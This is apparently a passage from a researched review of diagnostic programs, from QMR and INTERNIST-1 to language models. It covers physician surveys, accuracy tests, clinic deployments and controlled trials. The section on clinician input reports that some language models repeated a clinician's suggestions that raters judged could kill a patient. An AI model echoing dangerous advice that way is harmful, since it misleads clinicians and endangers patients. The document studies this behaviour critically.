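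These sessions came too late to explain the decision to build QMR, but they reveal a weakness in the surveys. Most respondents had never used the kind of program they were describing. A questionnaire in 1980 could hardly have uncovered demand for QMR's list of complications to check for in a diabetic patient, because few physicians would have thought to ask a computer for one.

Miller (1994) recommended studying practitioners' attitudes as part of evaluating diagnostic programs. Miller warned that physicians may not accept a program even if it is shown to work as intended, because social, cultural and financial issues matter as much as the technology.

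### Surveys on AI since 2023

The American Medical Association (AMA) has surveyed physicians about AI three times, in August 2023, November 2024 and early 2026. AMA (2025) compares the first two surveys, the second of which had 1,183 respondents. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) adds the third, which had 1,692 respondents. "Augmented intelligence" is the association's preferred name for AI.

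These physicians asked for different safeguards from the ones on the Stanford list, partly because the AMA offered them different choices. In 2026, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring it, and 86% wanted their own practice or hospital and its records vendor to guarantee data privacy. When asked which regulations would most increase their trust, 31% put clear liability rules first, more than chose any other option. Fifty-five percent wanted to be consulted on whether their practice adopted AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for the decision.

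In the AMA's 2024 survey, 77% of physicians said they would find it useful to have clear information and references explaining how an AI tool had reached its decisions. Only 58% thought it important to understand a model's inputs and outputs, which ranked 18th among 21 conditions for adopting AI. Physicians seem to care more about the grounds for a model's advice than about how the model works. The question about explaining decisions is closer to the one Teach and Shortliffe asked, but the AMA used different wording and a different scale, so the results do not show whether demand for explanations has risen or fallen since 1980.

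The AMA also asked about loss of skills, which the Stanford questionnaire had barely covered. In 2026, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause current medical students and residents to lose skills. Only 28% were as concerned about losing their own skills, though this rose to 35% among those with less than ten years in practice. The closest statement in 1980 was that a program should greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember. Responses averaged −0.08 and varied widely, so physicians were about evenly divided on whether that would be a good thing.

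### Intentions and use

The AMA's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) put the share of physicians using AI in their practices at 81%. The full results show that this includes 9% of respondents who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, and only 72% named at least one use. The 66% that the AMA reported for 2024 likewise included 18% who were unsure.

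| Share of physicians who... | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| use AI for at least one listed purpose | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| are unsure which tools their practice offers | not asked | 18% | 9% |
| use AI to summarize research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| use AI to assist diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

The growth is real even by the stricter count, although the AMA changed the answer options in 2024 and expanded the list of uses from 15 to 17 in 2026.

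Physicians' use of AI to summarize research has spread much faster than their use of it to help with diagnosis. They use AI mainly to look things up and write documents, which is consistent with QMR's design, but the survey does not show that they prefer to use it this way. Some may have no approved diagnostic tool at work, and others may worry about liability. The categories also overlap. A physician who asks a language model what the literature says about fever with a new heart murmur might count the answer as a research summary, even if it contains a differential diagnosis.

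In a 2024 survey, 72% of physicians expected AI to help with diagnostic ability, but only 12% used it to assist diagnosis. In total, 51% said they already used it for this purpose or would start within a year, but more than a year later the share using it was 17%.

The actual gap is probably smaller. In 2026 the AMA asked only physicians who considered the application relevant to their practice about future use, and it may have done the same in 2024. That year, 54% considered assistive diagnosis relevant. If only they answered, the 51% is about 28% of all physicians, still well above 17%. In 2026, 45% of the physicians who considered it relevant were using AI to assist diagnosis or expected to be by the end of the year.

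Even the figures for current use are physicians' reports, which AMA did not check against what their practices had installed. The figures do not measure how often a physician consults a tool or whether its answer ever changes a diagnosis. In 1984, Shortliffe and Clancey had proposed a stricter test of acceptance, in which clinicians would be given a program they were free to ignore and observed to see whether they came back to it.

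## Accuracy tests of programs without the physician

The most direct way to test a program's diagnostic accuracy is to leave the physician out. Researchers enter the findings from written cases with known diagnoses and check whether the right disease appears in the program's output. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 this way in 1982, and researchers now test language models similarly.

These tests mainly measure one of the three jobs in the Greek Oracle model, which is combining the evidence. The program seldom chooses the questions, because it receives the complete case at the start. Often it doesn't have to state a conclusion either, since many researchers count a case as a success if the right disease appears anywhere on a list. The length of the list therefore matters, because a program that listed every disease in its knowledge base would score very well but be useless. The share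 of cases in which the right disease comes first is a closer measure of what an oracle has to achieve.

### Four programs and 105 cases

By the early 1990s physicians could buy several diagnostic programs, but there was little evidence of how well they worked. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared four programs for internal medicine, QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case in the vocabulary that each program's developer supplied, and each program produced a ranked list of diagnoses. The experts also listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each case. These lists set the standard for judging the programs, and the study did not compare the experts' performance with the programs'.

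| Measure | Result across the four programs |
|---|---|
| Cases in which the program listed the correct diagnosis | 52% to 71% |
| Share of a program's diagnoses that the experts found relevant | 19% to 37% |
| Share of the experts' own list that a program suggested | less than half, on average |
| Relevant diagnoses that the experts had not thought of | about two per case |

At these rates, a list of 20 diagnoses would contain between four and seven worth considering. The physician would have to recognize and ignore the rest.

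The last row is the most favorable to the programs. They gave the kind of reminder Myers had wanted, even to experts who had written up the cases. However, the experts were judging the suggestions for a study, and a busy physician might not read far enough down the list to find them.

No program did best on every measure, so the ranking depends on which measure is used. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) later used seven scores for the same 105 cases in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. One score recorded only whether the program's knowledge base contained the diagnosis.

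### Kassirer's grade and Miller's objection

The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed the 1994 results with an editorial by its editor, Jerome Kassirer. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994) gave a grade of C in its full title. That seems fair or even generous for a program that is supposed to supply the diagnosis, because the right disease was missing from the list in 29% to 48% of cases.

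Miller replied in 1996 that testing a tool without its user tests the wrong thing. In his later history of the project, he argues that practitioners and society should treat a diagnostic program only as an adjunct to the clinician's skill. On this view, researchers should assess how well the physician diagnoses when using the program.

Miller was hardly neutral, since QMR was one of the four programs. His 1982 test of INTERNIST-1 without a physician was consistent with his later objection, because INTERNIST-1 was an oracle and most of QMR was not. The objection is weaker for QMR's full case analysis, which a physician could use much as the researchers did.

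Testing a program alone is still useful when a physician will direct it. If the program's list omits the right disease, the physician gets no reminder to consider it. A program that scores poorly can therefore give only limited help, though a good score does not guarantee that it will help.

The two sides disagreed more about how to test the programs than about how to use them. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the relevant information and ignore the rest. Miller and Masarie had recommended much the same division of work between physician and program in 1990.

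### DXplain and two language models

Three decades later, DXplain was still in use, and its knowledge base had grown to more than 2,680 disease profiles, over four times as many as QMR had in 1989. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with two general language models from early 2024, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Feldman's group works at the Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory that developed DXplain.

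The researchers used 36 difficult cases that three academic medical centers had written up from real patients. As far as they could tell, nobody had published the cases, so they were unlikely to be in the language models' training data. The case writers had removed any information that made the diagnosis obvious. The language models received the text of each case, while DXplain needed separate findings in its own vocabulary. Each system could include the right disease anywhere in a list of 25. No physicians attempted the cases for comparison.

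| Correct diagnosis | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| On the list, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

DXplain did better, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap between 72% and 64% is three patients. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites the comparison as evidence that systems like DXplain still surpass language models on unpublished cases, but 36 cases are too few to establish that. DXplain's knowledge base also contained all 36 diagnoses, an advantage a physician can't count on with a new patient.

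The overlap between the systems is more informative than their ranking. DXplain never listed the right disease for nine of the 36 patients, over several versions of each case with and without laboratory results. At least one of the language models listed it for six of those nine. DXplain listed the right disease in seven of the 12 cases that GPT-4 missed. Together, the three systems found 33 of the 36 diagnoses, but a physician would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per patient to benefit.

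Some of DXplain's failures resembled INTERNIST-1's. The profile of one blood disorder omitted a finding that the patient had. Another patient, with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, had had chest pain for three weeks. The knowledge base penalized the correct diagnosis too heavily for such a long illness and pushed it down the list.

Jia and colleagues found that a crude scoring method can still do about as well as a small language model on diagnostic exam questions. They counted how often each possible diagnosis appeared near each of a patient's symptoms in the model's training text, then combined the counts as if the symptoms were independent. INTERNIST-1's scores rested on a similar simplification. On 719 questions with five possible answers, the counting method got 46.7% right, while the model, OLMo 7B, got 44.1%. The two methods were often right on different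 questions. This is little evidence about today's much larger models, but it is a reason not to take a correct answer on a written question as proof of sophisticated reasoning.

### Choosing what to enter

To decide which findings to enter into DXplain, Feldman's group asked six physicians who did not know the diagnoses to mark up the cases, with three physicians reading each case. All three agreed on 91% of the findings when they marked every clinical finding, but on only 20% when they marked those relevant to a diagnosis. Half of the findings marked as relevant had been marked by only one of the three.

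A program that relies on a physician to pick out the important findings therefore receives different evidence depending on who uses it. The group reduced this problem by entering only findings that at least two physicians had marked, a check that a physician working alone does not have.

With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right disease in 72% of cases when it received all the findings and in 64% when it received only the relevant ones. The difference is again three patients, but it favors letting a program read the whole record, as Szolovits and Pauker wanted. It also weakens part of the case for QMR's design because, although physicians have knowledge that programs lack, they may also leave out findings that would have helped.

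### Language models on the journal's cases

CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the series used to test INTERNIST-1, are now a standard test for language models. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* gives results for 377 cases published from 2015 to early 2025. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of them and in its top ten in 84%.

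Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, on 143 cases from 2021 to 2024. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. They also asked it which test to order next, and two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of the cases where the question made sense.

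A model's training data might include published cases and their answers. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training data ended. The model listed the right disease in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Memorization therefore does not seem to explain most of its success.

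These figures are not directly comparable with INTERNIST-1's 58%, because that test counted several diagnoses per patient and excluded cases that its knowledge base did not cover. Language models have no fixed list of diseases, so researchers no longer have to exclude cases for that reason.

### A program that asks its own questions

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, designed a test in which the program has to gather the evidence. They turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step encounters. The program starts with a few sentences about the patient and can then ask questions and order tests before committing to a single diagnosis.

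A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases a finding only when the program requests it. If the program orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied "not available", but that reply was a clue that the program was on the wrong track.

This test comes closer than the others to an INTERNIST-1 consultation, because the program does all three of the oracle's jobs. With simple instructions, o3 reached the correct diagnosis in 78.6% of cases but ordered tests costing an average of $7,850 per patient. Nori's group at Microsoft then built a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks the panel's work. Using o3,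 this system diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at about $2,400 each. Another version combined the answers of several panels and got 85.5% right at about $7,200 each.

The panel member who argues against the leading diagnosis addresses a weakness that Pople had identified in INTERNIST-1, which could not check whether it was working on the right problem. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 settled on an antibiotic as the cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

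### Which physicians, and with what help

Nori and colleagues also gave the 56 most recent cases to 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, who questioned the same gatekeeper. The physicians' average accuracy was 20%, and the best physician reached 41%. The Microsoft system scored 80%, four times the physicians' average, but that ratio depends heavily on who the physicians were and what they could consult.

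| Physicians | What they could use | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalists (Nori and colleagues) | no search engines, language models or other online medical sources | 20% |
| 20 physicians from an earlier study (*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*) | any electronic search | 24% first, 45% in the top ten |
| The journal's expert discussants, 2000s–2010s (the same paper) | time to prepare and the medical literature | 86% |

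The rows differ in the physicians' task as well as the help available. The generalists had to gather the evidence themselves and give one answer, while the other physicians worked from a complete case. Still, the range from 20% to 86% shows how much the choice of physicians for comparison matters.

Nori's group had good reason to ban searching, because the answers to these cases are online. They acknowledge that physicians would normally look things up, ask colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist. But the ban also took away the kind of help that QMR was built to give. The result shows that the system beats generalists working from memory, but not how it would compare with generalists who had a good reference tool.

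The discussants are a much harder standard. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* compares them with o3 on 5,673 cases going back to 1923. The model was ahead by 74% to 62% in the 1940s, but about level with the discussants from the 1970s onwards, scoring 87% to their 86% in the 2000s and 2010s. That 87% is close to o3's score on recent cases when it could list ten diagnoses, and far above the 60% it scored on its first choice, so the model was probably counted as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere in its list. If so, the discussants may still have been better at settling on a single diagnosis.

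### Patients in an emergency department

In journal cases, a physician has already selected and ordered the details. Brodeur and colleagues warn that this may make language models look better than they would on ordinary hospital records, so they also tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two senior physicians, all working only from text, each listed possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from a computer.

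| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, at triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

Blois had expected computers to be most useful late in a case. The model was most accurate at the last stage, but its lead over the physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available. Blois's boundary between human and computer work seems to have moved a long way since 1980. It still exists because even at triage someone had met the patient and written down what seemed important.

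Another result from 2026 looks less favorable. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported that its researchers had tested 21 language models on a series of clinical scenarios. All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at drawing up a differential diagnosis earlier on. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, every model failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis. Any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure. Brodeur's graders gave credit for a list that contained the right disease or one very close to it, so a model could do well by their standard and still fail this stricter one.

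Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on six unpublished cases, which appear to come from the 105 that Berner's experts wrote. Its median score for diagnostic reasoning was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians in an earlier trial who could use conventional reference sources. With so few cases, the difference just missed statistical significance.

### When the case includes a physician's opinion

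A program's accuracy can change when a physician contributes to the diagnosis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated this with 61 of the journal's cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Without clinician input, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in up to 82.5% of cases. The researchers then gave each model the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and suggested next steps, and told it to do its own analysis.

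When the clinician's list included the right disease, the models listed it more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain probably came from copying the clinician's list. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points when the clinician's list omitted the right disease. GPT-4o, an older model, lost almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

The models also repeated bad advice. Expert raters thought some of the clinician's suggested next steps could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these suggestions, and Gemini 3 Pro at its most cautious setting repeated 11%.

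QMR's ranking depended on the findings the physician entered, but the physician's own opinion did not affect it. A language model given that opinion along with the evidence can repeat it as if it were an independent judgement. This is a reason to have the model assess the case before the physician gives it an opinion, which makes its role a little closer to the oracle's than QMR's designers intended.

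### Could a program answer alone?

The 1994 results showed that all four programs left the right disease off their lists too often to be used as oracles. The recent results remove that objection for the best language models, at least on difficult written cases, but they do not establish that a physician could safely accept a model's answer without checking it.

One reason is that the journal's cases can't be used to measure false alarms. Nori and colleagues point out that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 patients in a hypothetical ordinary clinic have a rare, serious disease, and a program correctly identifies 17 (85%). If it also wrongly diagnoses such a disease in 5% of the other 1,980 patients, it raises 99 false alarms. Only 17 of its 116 diagnoses of rare disease, about 15%, would be right. A program with an excellent record on CPCs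 could still perform like this.

Tests without a physician also can't predict how well a physician and a program will do together, because that depends on how well the physician can tell the program's good advice from bad. Researchers can measure this only by giving the program to physicians.

A diagnostic program still needs someone to obtain the findings. The gatekeeper in Nori's test answered every reasonable question in clear clinical language. Real patients forget when their symptoms began, and a hurried physician may not notice that the spleen is enlarged.

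## How diagnostic programs fared in practice

A diagnostic program can help a patient only if someone decides to consult it, enters the right findings and uses the answer sensibly. Miller distinguishes "in vitro" tests, done in artificial conditions, from "in vivo" tests, in which clinicians use a program while caring for patients. He accepts that in vitro tests should come first, for the patients' safety. But only use in practice can show whether a program is too clumsy for a busy clinician, or whether its advice is worth the time it takes.

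QMR often gave physicians new ideas when someone else operated it for them, but it did much less well as a program for them to buy, learn and use themselves.

### The Pittsburgh consultation service

In the late 1980s Richard Bankowitz, a physician on the QMR project, set up a diagnostic consultation service at Pittsburgh with Miller and colleagues. People who knew QMR well ran the program for the house staff, the doctors in training who were looking after the patients. The house staff listed their possible diagnoses before and after the consultation, and answered a questionnaire about what they now planned to do.

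In eight weeks the group identified 31 suitable cases.

| Effect of the consultation | Cases (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Added a diagnosis to the house staff's list | 14 |
| Changed the order of the list in other cases | 7 |
| Ruled out a diagnosis | 8 |
| Led the house staff to plan an extra laboratory test | 10 |
| Changed the order of the planned tests | 2 |
| Led the house staff to drop a laboratory test | 1 |

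The house staff rated the consultation helpful for managing the patient in 81% of cases, and educational in the same share.

Nearly half the consultations produced the kind of reminder Myers had hoped for. However, these figures include all changes, whether or not they helped the patient. An added diagnosis could be the right one or a false lead that meant another blood test for the patient, and the house staff planned extra tests ten times as often as they dropped one. The evaluation also had no comparison group, and doctors may think of another disease when they discuss a puzzling patient with any well-informed outsider, even without a computer.

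The service partly restored the arrangement that QMR was meant to end. The treating doctors passed on the patient's details and received diagnostic advice from a program that someone else operated. But they still made the final decision, and an experienced operator could use all of QMR's tools and discard its sillier suggestions, which INTERNIST-1 could not do. The results show what QMR could contribute when specialists ran it, but are little evidence of how well it would serve a tired physician using it alone.

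### Hospital patients in Calgary

Physicians at the University of Calgary later tried QMR on ordinary hospital records, with users who were familiar with the program but not expert in it. They reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients admitted to a teaching unit at Foothills Hospital between 1991 and 1993 and kept the 154 who had come in with a recent, undiagnosed illness and whose final diagnosis was firmly established.

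Two physicians extracted the information available when each patient was referred, leaving out the admitting doctor's impressions. Two others, who did not know the final diagnoses, independently entered the findings into QMR. This was not quite a test in live practice, because the patients had been discharged years earlier, but the cases were real and had not been chosen for their teaching value.

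| Where QMR put the correct diagnosis | Share of the 154 patients |
|---|---|
| First on the list | 23% |
| In the top five, first user | 40% |
| In the top five, second user | 36% |
| Anywhere on the list | 65% |

QMR's knowledge base did not contain the diagnosis for 17 of the patients. Excluding these patients raises the top-five figures only to 45% and 41%.

The Calgary team judged QMR's effectiveness limited. They thought five diagnoses a practical number for a clinician to investigate, but QMR sometimes suggested more than 150. For one woman with ten days of fever, nausea, headache and lower abdominal pain, it listed over 200 possibilities. Her actual illness, an abscess of the fallopian tube and ovary, was number 156, too far down the list for any physician to have found it.

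QMR also failed on a man with long-standing diabetes who had developed arthritis, fever, night sweats and increasing drowsiness over three days. He had a bacterial infection of the blood and joints, which was not among QMR's 85 suggestions. The team thought a clinician would have recognized the signs of infection at once. QMR correctly ranked lupus first for a young woman, but hers was a textbook case that an experienced internist could have diagnosed without help. Its best result among the team's examples was on a rare infection of the chest wall, actinomycosis, which it also ranked first.

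A program's accuracy depends greatly on how much the user already knows about the case. Caratozzolo had earlier entered all the final information from 27 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, and QMR put the right disease in its top five for 93% of them. The Calgary patients had only just been referred, which is when a physician most needs suggestions and when Blois had warned that computers would be least useful. The Calgary result was close to QMR's 35% for the top five in the 1994 comparison of four programs, so the difficult written cases used in that comparison had not understated its accuracy.

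The study also gives a rough idea of how often a hospital physician would have had a use for QMR. About one admission in seven met the criteria. QMR listed the right disease in its top five for about 5% of all admissions, including some patients whose diagnosis was obvious. The true share of puzzling patients was probably higher, because the criteria excluded anyone whose diagnosis was never confirmed. Even so, a ward physician would have had no reason to open the program for most patients.

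### Who enters the case

The two Calgary users got similar totals, 62 and 56 correct diagnoses in 154 cases, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). But they could have succeeded with different patients. If the team used McNemar's test, the standard one for comparing two results on the same patients, that p-value implies that one user succeeded and the other failed in roughly 40 to 60 cases. QMR's success would then have depended on the user for perhaps a third of the patients, even though both users had the same notes.

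The Pittsburgh group had known for years that this could be a problem. In 1987 Bankowitz, Miller and a colleague studied how users varied in picking out and entering findings from printed case histories. Bankowitz, Miller and Janosky (1991), in *A prospective analysis of inter-rater agreement*, had a physician and a physician's assistant choose QMR terms for the same 19 hospital inpatients. One practical reason for that comparison is that a physician might want someone else to enter the case.

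Variation between users matters more when the user also directs the program. INTERNIST-1 prompted the user for more findings, so it had some chance of recovering one that the user had left out. QMR's quick list used only the handful of findings the user entered. In Miller's endocarditis example, a physician who had not noticed the heart murmur would have entered only the fever, the slightly enlarged spleen and the anemia. Many other diseases cause all three, and the quick list would not have prompted the physician for heart findings. A physician who doubted the result could use QMR's other tools, but the Calgary study did not test whether that would have helped.

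Physicians still vary widely in what they enter, although language models accept ordinary prose. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 American physicians who had worked through practice cases with GPT-4, and found four habits in how they entered information (*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*).

| Approach | What the physician enters | Physicians who used it at least once |
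|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | the whole case | 15 |
| Selective copy-paster | the parts that seem relevant | 6 |
| Summarizer | a summary in the physician's own words | 4 |
| Searcher | a short question | 7 |

Nine of the 22 tried more than one approach. The two most common resemble the two Pittsburgh designs. A copy-paster hands over the case and reads what comes back, as INTERNIST-1's users did, while a searcher treats the chatbot much as QMR's makers hoped physicians would treat their electronic textbook. One searcher wanted to check an idea and did not want to have "a computer give me a diagnosis initially". One summarizer disliked pasting in the whole case because it felt like handing over all the thinking. But many copy-pasters chose their method because it was the least work, and when a program can read the whole case, using it as an oracle is easier than asking it a good question.

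Siden and colleagues expected that physicians who entered more of the case would do better. They checked this in the chat logs of 253 cases that physicians had completed in two earlier trials, adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases. No approach to entering the case was associated with higher scores. This suggests that physicians lose much of a chatbot's value at another step, perhaps when they read the answer and decide what to believe. It doesn't prove that the amount entered makes no difference, because the physicians chose their own approach and may have pasted in the cases they found hardest.

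### Free copies, a company and the end of QMR

The fullest account of ordinary physicians learning QMR comes from the annual meetings of the American College of Physicians, the professional body for internists. The College first invited Myers and his team to demonstrate the program. The sessions were popular, so the College let the team give free copies to physicians who registered for a tutorial of three half-days.

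Lectures had not been enough, and Miller says that only physicians who practiced on diagnostic problems of their own, with individual help, kept using QMR for long. Such training is expensive, and three half-days is a lot of time for a physician who may need the program for only one patient in seven.

By then QMR was too mature for research funding. Miller explains that federal agencies pay for new ideas and lose interest once a project mainly needs maintenance. Its developers must then get their own institution to support it, give it away and charge a small maintenance fee, or sell it. The QMR group chose to sell. Masarie formed his company in 1990, and a year or two later First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company along with the license to market QMR. The University of Pittsburgh kept ownership of the knowledge base and the diagnostic programs.

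In the mid-1990s a copy of QMR cost $495 and came on three diskettes with a 229-page manual full of exercises. Sales faltered, and by 2010 the program was off the market.

The tutorials give some support to Miller's suspicion that poor training was to blame, but physicians who give up three half-days of a conference to learn a diagnostic program are probably enthusiasts who would have persisted with it anyway. Nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained buyers.

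Training might have taught the Calgary users to query QMR more skillfully, but it would not have added the 17 missing diagnoses to the knowledge base. A physician who uses a program only now and then will also forget much of the training. The training hypothesis and the complaint about typing probably describe the same problem, which is that using QMR took a lot of effort and helped only occasionally.

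Several groups tried to reduce the effort of using diagnostic programs. Miller's history cites work on a speech interface for QMR in 1991 and 1992, and two projects, in 1993 and 1994, that linked the program to a computerized patient record, as Szolovits and Pauker had recommended. Most hospitals did not yet have electronic records to link to.

In the mid-1990s, Wolfram predicted that QMR would succeed mainly as an electronic textbook. This was reasonable, because looking something up takes less typing than entering a case, is useful for patients whose diagnosis is already known, and gives an answer the physician can judge at once. The prediction was wrong about QMR, because the textbook disappeared along with the rest of the program. It was a better guess about what physicians would want from computers in general, if the recent American surveys are a guide, since far more physicians report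 using AI to summarize research than to assist diagnosis.

### Reminders on the children's ward

Isabel, a later program for children's illnesses, took less effort to use. It took a description of the patient and returned a short list of diagnoses the doctor might have missed. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006) followed doctors who used it during urgent care and recorded their plans before and after they saw its advice. These doctors operated the program themselves, unlike the Pittsburgh house staff.

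In 125 cases, doctors considered an average of 2.2 diagnoses before using Isabel and 3.2 after. The average number of tests rose only from 2.7 to 2.9, or about one extra test for every five patients, and the number of treatments did not change. The doctors added no harmful tests or treatments after using Isabel, and none dropped an important diagnosis from the original list. This eases the concern that an oracle will lead physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis when the computer disagrees. Isabel's lists of ten suggestions per patient were also short enough to avoid the trouble that Calgary had with QMR. Isabel suggested 469 different diagnoses over the whole study, so its suggestions varied between patients.

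Doctors who started a consultation with Isabel did not always finish it. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* identifies five factors that predicted whether they would: the doctor's grade, the time of day, the hospital, support from senior colleagues and ease of access to a computer. All five describe the doctor or the workplace, so a more accurate program would not have changed them.

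### Penda Health in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi that provide primary and urgent care around the clock. It had spent years trying to build decision support into its clinicians' work before it used a language model. Its first system used decision trees in the electronic patient record to produce reminders for some common conditions, but the rules could not handle the variety of patients. Penda then tried an early language-model assistant. Care improved in some respects when clinicians received its feedback, but Penda concluded that it had to get clinicians to use the tool more, and that the tool should intervene at the important decisions without producing too many alerts.

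In everyday practice, false alarms lead to alert fatigue. Clinicians who see too many pointless warnings start to dismiss them all, including the important ones.

The next version, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. At set points in the visit, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis or treatment, a language model from OpenAI reviews what the clinician has written. A green signal means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red signal marks a possible danger that the clinician has to look at before going on, but the clinician still decides what to do.

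*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues estimate that using it throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

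This is much stronger evidence than anything QMR's makers had from practice. It comes from a comparison of tens of thousands of unselected patients, most of them with the common complaints that published teaching cases leave out. However, Penda and OpenAI built and tested the tool together. The raters worked from written records, and clinicians got AI Consult's feedback on those records, so some of the improvement may be in note-taking. Patients of the two groups of clinicians did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards, but a difference would be hard to detect because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway.

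Korom and colleagues attribute the results partly to a design that fitted the clinic's routine and partly to Penda's campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. The Pittsburgh group had reached a similar view at its tutorials. A hospital that simply switched on the same software might see a smaller benefit.

AI Consult divides the work differently from both Pittsburgh programs. The clinician questions the patient and states the conclusion, as with QMR, and the program weighs the evidence. Its closest precedent is the QMR function that checked a physician's suspected diagnosis against the findings. Physicians had to think of using that function, whereas AI Consult checks every visit automatically, so clinicians at Penda don't choose when to consult it, though they still control the decision. They also don't have to type anything extra, because the record is already on the screen.

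## Controlled trials of physicians using the older programs

In the 1990s researchers began to run the kind of test Miller had asked for, in which physicians used the program themselves. In the most common design, each physician diagnosed cases without the program and then with it. This avoids mistaking a difference in skill between two groups for an effect of the program. The design also fits QMR's premise, and Friedman's later theorem, that a person does better with the program than without it.

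These trials found that QMR helped physicians modestly with difficult cases, and that physicians sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis after using it. The trials did not test whether physicians did better when they directed the program than when they received its diagnosis.

### QMR and Iliad at three universities

Ten years before proposing the theorem, Charles Friedman led a trial of two programs, QMR and Iliad, reported in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999). The researchers recruited 216 people at three universities that had not helped to develop either program: the University of Illinois at Chicago, the University of Michigan and the University of North Carolina. A third were faculty physicians, a third were senior residents (doctors in the later years of specialist training), and a third were fourth-year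 medical students. Half of each group used QMR and half used Iliad.

The researchers prepared 36 difficult cases based on real patients. After some training, each participant took nine of them. For each case, the participant listed possible diagnoses in order, worked through the case with the program, and then wrote a second list.

Both programs ranked diseases according to the findings the user entered. Iliad covered 920 diseases and gave each one an estimated probability. QMR covered 623 and still used ratings like INTERNIST-1's, but it also had functions for refining a list, such as comparing two diseases directly.

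The researchers lost one participant's data, which left 215 people and 1,935 consultations. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Right diagnosis on the second list | Missing from the second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the first list | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Missing from the first list | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The right diagnosis was on 39.5% of the first lists and 45.4% of the second. That is a net gain of 115 cases, or about one for every 17 consultations. In almost half of the consultations, the participant missed the diagnosis both before and after using the program.

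The net figure combines 232 cases in which participants added the right diagnosis with 117 in which they dropped it. They added it in 20% of the cases they had first missed and dropped it in 15% of those they had first got right. If they had made the same additions without dropping any correct diagnoses, they would have had the right diagnosis in 51% of cases. By contrast, no doctor using Isabel on real children dropped an important diagnosis after reading its suggestions.

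### A second look at the case

Some participants would probably have changed their lists without any program. They had more time to think about each case on the second pass, and entering the findings may have made them notice something they had skipped. The trial had no group that reviewed the cases a second time without a computer, so its results combine the effect of the program with the effect of a second look.

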